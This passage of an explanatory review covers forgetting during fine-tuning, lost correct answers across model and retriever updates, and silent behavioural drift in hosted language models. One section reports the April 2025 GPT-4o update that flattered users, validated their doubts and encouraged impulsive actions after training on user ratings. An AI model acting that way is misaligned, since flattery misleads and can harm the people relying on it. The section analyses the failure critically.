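The first term is 1.39 when β is 75%, 0.29 when β is 25%, and zero only when β is zero. Training can therefore always reduce the error by giving less probability to the old behaviour, even if the model already represents both behaviours perfectly. The result also holds when the two behaviours overlap. But this analysis leaves out the questions the model is asked. A real model can learn to use the new behaviour only for new kinds of question, and developers stop training early, so complete forgetting is the extreme case.

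The analysis of reinforcement learning assumes a target that includes the old behaviour, so the best solution keeps the right share of it. A penalty for moving away from the original model can supply such a target. The pull on the old behaviour during training is roughly proportional to e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the old and new humps in standard deviations. This factor is about 0.6 at a distance of 2 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8, so new tasks that overlap heavily with old ones put the old behaviour at greater risk.

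Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also starts to forget when the model's initial attempts at the new task are far from the correct answers. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, which concerned the distance between the old and new behaviour. Reinforcement learning thus forgets least when the new behaviour is distinct from the old and the model can already partly produce it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan don't fully explain why reinforcement learning also forgot little without a penalty in both sets of experiments. *RL's Razor* has an argument for that case, but it holds only under idealised conditions.

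The analysis also shows that replay helps the two methods differently. If 10% of the data for supervised fine-tuning show the old behaviour, the best solution is a model that shows it in 10% of its answers. In reinforcement learning, replay leaves the best solution unchanged but makes training more reliable. If only 1% of a model's answers show the old behaviour, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none, and that training step works as if the old behaviour didn't exist. Replacing an average of 5% of each batch with old examples cuts that chance to 2%.

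### Fresh answers and self-distillation

Generating new answers at every step takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can get much of the benefit if the model generates new answers only at the start of each pass through the data. A program keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on them. In tests on two Qwen models, this method matched or beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new task, with mild or no forgetting.

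That method still needs a way to check answers automatically. Often developers have only examples of good answers, such as a doctor's explanations. For this case, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the fact that language models can follow an example in their instructions without any change to their weights. One model serves as both student and teacher:

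1. The student answers a question without seeing the expert's answer.
2. The teacher, a copy of the model, receives the question and the expert's answer as an example. It calculates the probabilities it would give to each next piece of text in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small distance towards the student's, by 1% to 5% of the gap, and the process repeats.

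The teacher is the original model with an expert's answer to follow. Having that answer raised its success rate at choosing software tools from 42% to 100%. Its outputs also stayed closer to the original model's usual outputs than those of a model after supervised fine-tuning, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights. Each cell gives the score on the new task and the average score on the six old tests used in *RL's Razor*. "Repair" means distilling from the original model on general questions after supervised fine-tuning.

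| New task | Original (%) | Supervised (%) | Supervised with repair (%) | Self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 66.0 / 60.2 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 35.6 / 62.6 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

When one model learned all three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost each skill after moving to the next task. Self-distillation also worked for teaching new facts. After training on articles about natural disasters of 2025, the self-distilled model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning.

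Distilling from the same teacher on a fixed set of the teacher's answers worked less well, so the benefit of training on the student's own answers doesn't come only from having a good teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results by reducing the divergence from teacher to student, the direction associated with supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that whose answers the model trains on matters more than the direction of the divergence.

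Self-distillation needs a model that is good at following examples. On the chemistry task, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. The student can also learn to use phrases such as "Based on the text" when there is no text, although ignoring the first few words of each answer during training mostly prevents this. Self-distillation also has trouble making large changes in style, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it didn't before.

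### Exchanged answers behind a steady average

The old-task scores in the table are averages of six tests, so they can hide a large loss in a skill that a company's product depends on. After self-distillation on chemistry, the average fell by only one point, from 65.5% to 64.5%. But instruction following fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, while programming rose from 65.8% to 68.9% and one of the common-sense tests rose from 71.1% to 73.1%.

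In the same run, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 71.7% to 70.7%, which is consistent with a negative flip rate from 1% to 29.3% of all questions. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* also measure forgetting with such scores, so their results describe average losses. Staying close to the original model probably keeps more individual answers unchanged, but none of these studies measured this.

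### Newer work on self-distillation

*iSDFT* (September 2026) generalizes self-distillation by letting developers set how much of the teacher's information the target contains, so they can trade new learning for stability. The original method is the special case where the target contains all of that information. The paper describes this as the choice with maximum plasticity, because it trains the student all the way to the teacher.

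*Learning without Overwriting* (October 2026) proves under its assumptions that self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning learn a single task about equally well. In the experiments above, self-distillation scored 4 to 7 points higher on new tasks, so either the theory omits something that matters in practice or the advantage depends on those tasks and settings. The paper also finds that self-distillation must give up some accuracy on a single task to retain earlier knowledge.

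### Google's sleep framework

Self-distillation stores new knowledge in the same weights as old knowledge. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October 2026, presents a method that adds weights instead. The method builds on *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), which proposes reducing forgetting by treating a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. In models that use this approach, some blocks of weights update often and others rarely. The blocks that update often learn quickly but soon overwrite what they hold.

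Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, give the details. While in use, the model takes in new information. Before a fast block updates, the model enters a "sleep" phase with little or no new input, and the first part of this phase copies the block's knowledge into a slower one:

1. Calculate the fast block's next update without applying it.
2. Add a small set of new weights to the next slower block, and freeze all the others.
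3. Use the model as it was before the update as the teacher. The student is the model with the planned update and the new weights.
4. Train only the new weights, so that the student reproduces the teacher's probabilities on text the student writes. A reward also encourages the student to continue the teacher's texts as the teacher did.
5. Apply the update, and clear any extra weights that earlier sleep phases added to the fast block.

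If a fast block updates ten times as often as the next one, this happens ten times before the slower block's own update.

In the second part, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about what it has recently taken in, with some randomly chosen parts of the network switched on to encourage unusual combinations. A filter keeps the texts likely to change the weights most, plus a few random ones. A separate copy of the model trains on each text, and reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write texts that improved a copy's test score.

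Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about passages it had trained on but could no longer see. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data.

| Method | Correct after 1 passage (%) | Correct after 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, with four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
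| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from dreaming, and SEAL already achieved much of that improvement. The table measures how well a model learns new facts, so it provides little evidence about forgetting.

A translation test is more relevant to forgetting. Models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in their original training. A model that relied only on material in its instructions did much worse when it learned the languages in sequence than when it learned each alone. With three stages of consolidation, a model that learned both in sequence nearly matched its results on each language alone. Supervised fine-tuning did worse on at least one of the languages than using only the instructions.

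Behrouz and colleagues did not run the six old tests used in the studies of reinforcement learning and self-distillation, so it is hard to compare how much general ability each method preserves. Old answers can still change when the old weights are frozen, because the new weights can affect the output for old questions and the fast block still changes. The model also keeps growing, because clearing the extra weights frees space only in the faster blocks. The slowest block has nowhere to pass its knowledge on, so its added weights accumulate.

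## Language-model version updates: predicting which answers will be lost

The fine-tuning studies measured forgetting with average scores, but Sheng and Lu counted the individual answers lost when one released language model replaces another. They compared five pairs of versions from the open-weight Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest, Qwen3, dates from April 2025.

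MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of advanced knowledge, GSM8K and MATH contain math problems, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests. Each cell in the table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the negative flip rate (NFR), here measured as a share of the questions the old version got right.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
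|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +2.1 / 29.3% | −0.6 / 29.1% | +1.8 / 28.3% | +8.2 / 27.4% | +14.2 / 24.7% |
| GPQA | +4.5 / 41.5% | +1.1 / 29.4% | +1.3 / 30.2% | +2.5 / 44.9% | +7.6 / 47.2% |
| GSM8K | +3.1 / 2.6% | +4.8 / 8.1% | +12.7 / 23.6% | +9.2 / 4.2% | +35.6 / 4.9% |
| MATH | +7.5 / 5.2% | +23.6 / 20.0% | +1.8 / 55.2% | +19.6 / 6.1% | +32.0 / 17.7% |
| HumanEval | +1.2 / 12.0% | +6.1 / 19.8% | +13.0 / 23.3% | +6.1 / 10.4% | +18.3 / 25.4% |
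| MBPP | +2.8 / 13.5% | +2.2 / 10.1% | +9.4 / 14.0% | +8.5 / 11.7% | +15.0 / 12.9% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but every update lost some correct answers. The losses could be large even when accuracy rose sharply. Gemma 2 scored 18.3 points higher than its predecessor on HumanEval but failed a quarter of the problems the older model had solved.

Lucky guesses inflate the multiple-choice figures for lost answers. Qwen 2.5 got 147 of 448 GPQA questions right. With four options per question, its 301 errors imply about 100 lucky guesses, so luck could explain all 61 answers lost in the update to Qwen3. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, luck could explain about half of the 365 answers lost in the same update.

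Other losses are plainly mistakes by the new version. In one GSM8K problem, a dance teacher gives 5 classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen 2.5 counted 33 classes a week and correctly answered $7,425. Qwen3 counted only one class per weekday, for a total of 13, and answered $2,925. In a programming problem, n cars drive towards n others, and the program must return the number of collisions. Qwen 2.5 correctly wrote n × n. Qwen3 wrote n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs within a single group of n cars.

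The effect of an update can also depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models judge how relevant passages were to search queries. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement with human judges fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompting method but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with another.

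### Random variation or real change?

Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If the old and new versions each have a 70% chance of getting a question right, running each once will produce a negative flip 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), even though the chance of a correct answer hasn't changed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation in answers to the same question prediction variance and separates it from the variance due to differences between questions.

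Sheng and Lu used greedy decoding, which avoids random choices by always taking the most probable token. Their counts are therefore repeatable, and they reflect what users would experience if a service used greedy decoding too. But a greedy answer can still flip when the top tokens are almost equally probable.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, proposes asking each version every question ten times and calculating a reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved:

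index = (new success rate − old success rate) / standard error of the difference

An index value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. Cacioli tested this on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. For Llama 3 and 3.1, comparing one greedy run of each version flagged 329 questions as changed, but 25% of them had no reliable change by the index. The comparison also missed 42% of the reliable changes.

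These error rates are uncertain because the index is too lenient for some questions. Cacioli uses the same standard error for every question in a pair of models, and for Llama a difference of two answers in ten counts as a reliable change. If a question's true success rate stayed at 50%, a difference that large would still occur by chance about half the time. Cacioli also reports conflicting totals for Llama, with 591 reliably changed questions in one place and 426 in another.

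Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, provide stronger evidence. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points between versions and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing many questions. When they randomly shuffled answers between the two versions being compared, they found no reliable changes.

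| Update | Test | Change in average accuracy (points) | Questions reliably improved (%) | Questions reliably worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
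| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

Random variation alone therefore can't explain the losses, even in much stronger models than those Sheng and Lu tested. The rates would probably be lower on many other tests, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests with many questions that the models got right only some of the time.

Some of the losses were in formatting. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict grading but only 0.04 points below when the grader ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice such a change, but it could break a program that reads the model's output. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes similar problems in a small manual check of Anthropic's Claude models, including explanatory text in answers that were supposed to contain only code.

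### Signals that might reveal a lost answer

Sheng and Lu looked for signals that a program could compute while the models are in use, without knowing the correct answer. The main ones were:

- **Confidence.** For multiple-choice questions, this is the highest probability the new model gives to any option. For written answers, it is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token it wrote.
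- **Margin.** This is the gap between the logits of the top two options.
- **Likelihood drift.** This compares how probable the same answer is under each model. If the new model gives every token of its answer a probability of 0.8 and the old model gives each 0.5, the drift is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47.
- **Token-level KL divergence.** This compares the two models' probabilities for the 50 likeliest tokens at each step and averages the result over the answer.
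- **Representation drift.** Each model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, or vector. The drift is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two models' vectors. It requires vectors of equal length, which only three of the five pairs had.

A signal can appear useful only because it repeats information already in the new model's confidence. To check for this, Sheng and Lu trained a simple statistical model to predict negative flips from confidence alone, then trained it again with one more signal. They counted the signal as useful only if it improved predictions on questions not used in training. They measured prediction quality with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen negative flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

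On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85. Adding the old model's margin helped for only one of the five updates. On GPQA, it helped for all five, but by at most 0.05.

For written answers, the table gives the AUROC of confidence alone and the change from adding likelihood drift, measured on the new model's answer.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
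|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.76 / −0.005 | 0.65 / −0.007 | 0.69 / +0.037 | 0.78 / +0.003 | 0.62 / −0.065 |
| MATH | 0.68 / +0.079 | 0.61 / +0.007 | 0.63 / +0.059 | 0.57 / −0.007 | 0.67 / +0.055 |
| HumanEval | 0.80 / −0.012 | 0.76 / +0.035 | 0.70 / −0.112 | 0.75 / +0.042 | 0.42 / +0.215 |
| MBPP | 0.69 / +0.069 | 0.76 / +0.020 | 0.79 / −0.023 | 0.66 / +0.103 | 0.62 / +0.075 |

Likelihood drift helped most often on MATH and the programming tests, and token-level KL divergence gave similar results. Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence works well when an answer is a single choice, but a program written with high confidence can fail because of an error anywhere in it. No signal was best in every case; for the update from Qwen 2 to 2.5, likelihood drift made predictions slightly worse on MATH, but representation drift averaged over the whole answer raised AUROC by 0.135.

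The largest gain in the table, for Gemma on HumanEval, started from a low baseline. Confidence alone did worse than chance, and adding likelihood drift raised the score only to about 0.64. The HumanEval results are also imprecise because each update had just 10 to 17 negative flips.

Combining all the signals that compare the two versions rarely helped. The combination beat the best single signal by more than 0.01 AUROC in only 4 of 30 cases, and in one case it lowered AUROC by 0.198.

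These tests used only questions that the old version had answered correctly. A developer who knew the old answers were correct would hardly need a signal for multiple-choice or mathematics questions, because any different answer from the new version would be wrong. A more practical test includes every question. On MMLU-Pro, this lowered the AUROC of confidence to between 0.59 and 0.63, since a model can also be unsure of questions that both versions get wrong. The AUROC of likelihood drift sometimes fell less. It went from 0.74 to 0.72 for Llama on MBPP, but from 0.64 to 0.52 for Gemma on HumanEval.

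### Sending risky questions back to the old version

Sheng and Lu also tried using the signals to decide which version should answer. A program ranks the questions by risk, and the old version answers the riskiest 10%. Giving the old version a random 10% instead would repair about a tenth of the negative flips.

| Update and test | Negative flips repaired, using confidence (%) | Negative flips repaired, using a signal that compares versions (%) | Change in accuracy with that signal (points) |
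|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 → 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0 | 26.7 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, MBPP | 15.4 | 30.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2, HumanEval | 0.0 | 29.4 | +1.8 |

Falling back to the old version also brings back its mistakes. For Llama, the fallback repaired 8 of 26 negative flips but undid 8 of the new version's corrections. Only Gemma showed a clear gain, and its 1.8 points on HumanEval amount to about three problems. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

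The fallback also requires keeping both models running. Gemma's signal was measured on the old model's answer, so the old model had to answer every question before the program could select which answers to use. On this evidence, the fallback is a poor way to raise accuracy. It could still suit a developer who would rather leave an old error uncorrected than lose a correct answer.

### Training the new version to keep old answers

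Developers who train a model themselves can try to prevent the losses. Many companies adapt a general language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of added weights. When a new general model comes out, they have to train a new adapter. *MUSCLE*, by Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues, mostly at Apple, adds a second round of training to make the new adapter more compatible with the old one.

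At each token of the training text, a KL penalty pulls the model being trained towards the new task model if it predicts the token correctly, and towards the old task model if it doesn't. Focal distillation instead bases the strength of the pull on whether the old version was right. Echterhoff and colleagues' method reduced negative flips on one test by 34%, compared with 20% when they imitated the old model only where it was right.

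The table shows results for Llama and for Phi, Microsoft's family of small models. The NFR here is calculated over all questions. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of language understanding.

| Update and test | Accuracy: old / new / new with MUSCLE (%) | NFR: without / with MUSCLE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → 2, HellaSwag | 72.7 / 72.9 / 79.5 | 10.3 / 6.1 |
| Llama 1 → 2, GSM8K | 24.5 / 33.1 / 36.7 | 8.5 / 7.6 |
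| Phi 1.5 → 2, HellaSwag | 69.8 / 78.0 / 77.9 | 3.1 / 3.3 |
| Phi 1.5 → 2, GSM8K | 30.0 / 48.2 / 50.7 | 5.9 / 4.2 |
| Phi 1 → 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4 / 30.0 / 27.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 |

MUSCLE's best result was a 41% cut in the negative flip rate (NFR), for Llama on HellaSwag. About half of that came from higher accuracy, because a more accurate model has fewer errors of any kind. The relative NFR, which adjusts for accuracy, fell by only 21%, from 0.52 to 0.41. The Phi updates brought larger accuracy gains, and MUSCLE barely changed their NFR on the multiple-choice tests. It did cut the NFR on GSM8K by 29% when Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5. Imitating Phi 1, which solved only 3.4% of the GSM8K problems, lowered the new model's accuracy on that test by 3 points. Echterhoff and colleagues didn't test updates that change how the model divides text into tokens, such as Llama 2 to 3.

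Raphael Schumann and colleagues at Amazon proposed a simpler method in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*. Developers train the old model further on the old and new data together, then average the two versions' weights:

final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

With α at 0.25, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 during training ends at 0.5. A larger α preserves more of the old answers but gives up more of the improvement. Developers can try many values without retraining, and the finished model is no slower.

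The researchers tested this on text classifiers built from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. For a classifier that sorts customers' banking questions, ordinary retraining with more data raised accuracy from 82.8% to 86.2%, with an NFR of 3.0%. Training from the old model instead cut the NFR to 1.6% at the same accuracy, and averaging the weights cut it to 0.8%, with 85.5% accuracy. For requests to a voice assistant, the NFR fell from 3.3% to 1.4% with no loss of accuracy. But when an update added a fourth category to a news article classifier, averaging didn't lower the NFR compared with ordinary retraining.

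Averaging works only if the new version starts from the old one's weights. When the researchers instead trained the new version from the general model, averaging the two versions produced models with low accuracy. Developers can't average Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 because the two networks have different sizes. The method therefore suits routine retraining better than a move to a new generation of models. The researchers left models that write text for future work.

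### Replacing only the retriever

A system can lose correct answers even if its language model stays the same. Many systems use a retriever to search a collection of documents and give the model the most relevant passages with each question. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a standard method based on matching words, with three neural retrievers. They counted a negative flip when BM25 had found at least one relevant passage and the new retriever found none.

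All three replacements found relevant passages for more questions than BM25 did. On Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia, the number with a relevant passage in the top ten results rose from 1,600 with BM25 to 2,959 with the best replacement, but that replacement failed on 63 questions where BM25 had succeeded. The three replacements lost 3.9% to 6.1% of BM25's successes on this dataset and 9.2% to 12.4% on a set of financial questions. If the system used only the top passage, they lost 8.6% to 37.5%, depending on the retriever and dataset.

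HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from several passages. Losses on this dataset were only about 2% when Irankhah and Arif required just one relevant passage among the top ten results, but rose to between 12.3% and 17.3% when they required all the relevant passages.

Combining the old and new rankings reduced the losses. One method gives each passage a score of 1/(60 + rank) in each ranking, adds the two scores and keeps the ten best passages. With one retriever on Natural Questions, this cut lost questions from 97 to 23, but it also reduced the net gain over BM25 from 1,177 questions to 873. On HotpotQA, it cut lost questions from 143 to 24 and raised the net gain from 604 to 677.

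Losing a passage often didn't mean losing a correct answer. When Irankhah and Arif gave the HotpotQA passages to Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, only 15% to 21% of the retrieval flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In most of the other cases, the model had already been wrong with BM25's passages. Of the 79 questions it had answered correctly with BM25's passages, it got 76 wrong with the new ones. A stronger language model would probably have had more correct answers to lose.

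## Hosted language models that change under the same name

Anyone can download two versions of an open-weight model and compare them, as Sheng and Lu did. But most people use language models that run on a provider's servers. Their software sends each question with the name of a model, and the provider decides which system that name refers to. If the provider changes the system, the same question can get a different answer. This is an example of behavioural drift, which means any change over time in how a deployed system responds to the same inputs, whatever the cause.

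### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports the best-known measurements of behavioural drift. It compares answers to the same questions from the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT.

| Test | GPT-4: March / June (%) | GPT-3.5: March / June (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct | 84.0 / 51.1 | 49.6 / 76.2 |
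| Counting "happy" numbers, correct | 83.6 / 35.2 | 30.6 / 48.2 |
| Code that passes its tests as delivered | 52.0 / 10.0 | 22.0 / 2.0 |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52.0 / 70.0 | 46.0 / 48.0 |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0 / 5.0 | 2.0 / 8.0 |

The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, and Gizmodo reported that GPT-4 had gone from being right nearly every time to being right 2.4% of the time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that this showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. The March version listed the possible divisors and then said that none of them worked, without doing the divisions.

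Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own to the test, and the table shows the results. The June version still recognised only 12 of the 500 primes (2.4%), but its score now included correct answers on nearly all the composites.

The March version's 84% seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, since always answering "prime" would score 50%. The results probably differ because the tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out those with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called numbers with those endings composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%, so the March result is weak evidence that GPT-4 could ever test for primes.

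In the code tests, the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, the June version solved more problems than the March version.

The happy-number test also suggests that GPT-4's behaviour changed. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits leads to 1, as 13 does by way of 10. The prompt asked the models to work step by step, but the average length of GPT-4's reply fell from 2,164 characters to 10. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, GPT-4 scored 27% in March and 32% in June.

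Narayanan and Kapoor expect a model's abilities to stay much the same between updates. In their view, abilities come mainly from the expensive initial training, while providers repeat only the fine-tuning, which mostly changes behaviour. This is a reasonable reading of these tests but not a safe general rule, because fine-tuning lowered old-task scores considerably in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues.

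They also stress that a change in a model's behaviour can break a product, just as a loss of ability can. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, it followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, largely because it had begun to capitalise the answer. Drift can also fix a product, as it did for a program that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia. The program answered 1.2% of its questions correctly with the March version, because it often couldn't read the model's output, and 37.8% with the June version.

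Random variation can't explain all of these changes. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between versions, but only 2.8% when the researchers ran the March version twice and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4 changed 12.2% of its answers and its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, so between 4.2% and 8.2% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong (negative flips).

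James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general," whether the models were getting better or worse. The study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered at the same time. Developers could keep requesting the March version for a while, but anyone using a general name got whichever version OpenAI had assigned to it.

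### The flattering update of April 2025

ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had no such choice when OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates its models' answers by combining several reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

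Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the frank answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the split is 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. A modest shift in weights can therefore change which answer training favours. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a separate test of each change.

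The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests before the release, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training on the same kind of ratings had probably amplified the flattery, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

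By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI. That night it quickly reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a model's release even when its metrics are good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

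### What a model's name leaves open

The change to the system prompt altered GPT-4o's behaviour without altering its weights. Providers can also change the filters that block certain requests, the documents a system searches, the amount of reasoning it does, or the rules for choosing which model answers a question. To save money, they may also quantise the weights, which means storing them with fewer digits.

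Some of these changes are accidents. In 2025 Anthropic found three bugs in the systems that served Claude. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that routing errors alone affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with no change to the interface developers used. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents that year in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

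Providers can also move a name from one model to another on purpose. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. A general name like this is called an alias, while a pinned name is meant to keep pointing to one fixed version, or snapshot.

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of what outsiders can learn about such changes from nine model providers.

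| What outsiders can find | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented name that developers can pin | 5 |
| A list of which version each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety report naming the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to match the served model to its published evaluation | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07". No public information links these names. Only Anthropic names the version it tested, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions. Outsiders also cannot independently verify that the Anthropic model answering a request is the one in the report.

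None of the seven providers with both a chatbot and a developer service disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running. Eight of the nine providers kept a public log of changes, but these logs covered new models and prices better than changes to how existing models behaved.

The same model can also differ from one hosting company to another. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default. Together AI disclosed how it quantised an open-weight OpenAI model, while Groq served the same model without a similar disclosure. Replicate comes closest to a solution by labelling each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the deployed files that changes if the files do. Users still have to trust that Replicate runs the files the hash identifies.

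The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a provider changes its models often or secretly. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence.

### An experiment that reversed in a month

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) attributes an unusually large change to a silent update. In the experiment, one language model answered questions using different strategies, such as working step by step, and GPT-4o judged the answers. A program then used the winning strategies more often. Liu measured how much practice on one kind of task changed the program's final strategies for another. A score of 0 means no effect, and Liu counted any score above 0.5 as a strong effect.

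In May 2026, the average score over eight runs was 1.18. In June, each of eight runs scored exactly 0 with the same procedure and the same dated model name, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Liu concludes that the only plausible explanation is a silent update to GPT-4o.

That is Liu's inference, and there are other explanations. The requests went through a third-party proxy, so the proxy may have changed instead of the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines similar resellers for services sold under one model's name whose answers match another's. Liu doesn't establish that the proxy substituted another model here. An exact zero in every run is also suspicious, because the procedure chooses strategies at random. Failed requests could have caused it by leaving the program's strategies unchanged throughout.

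On 27 June, Liu ran the experiment through a different service and again found strong effects, averaging 0.99 in one direction and 1.17 in the other. Liu reasonably takes this as evidence that the original effect was real. It also makes a lasting update to GPT-4o a less likely cause of the reversal. Whatever the cause, a user of the June service would have had the same problem, because the results reversed while the model's name stayed the same.

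### Detecting a change from outside

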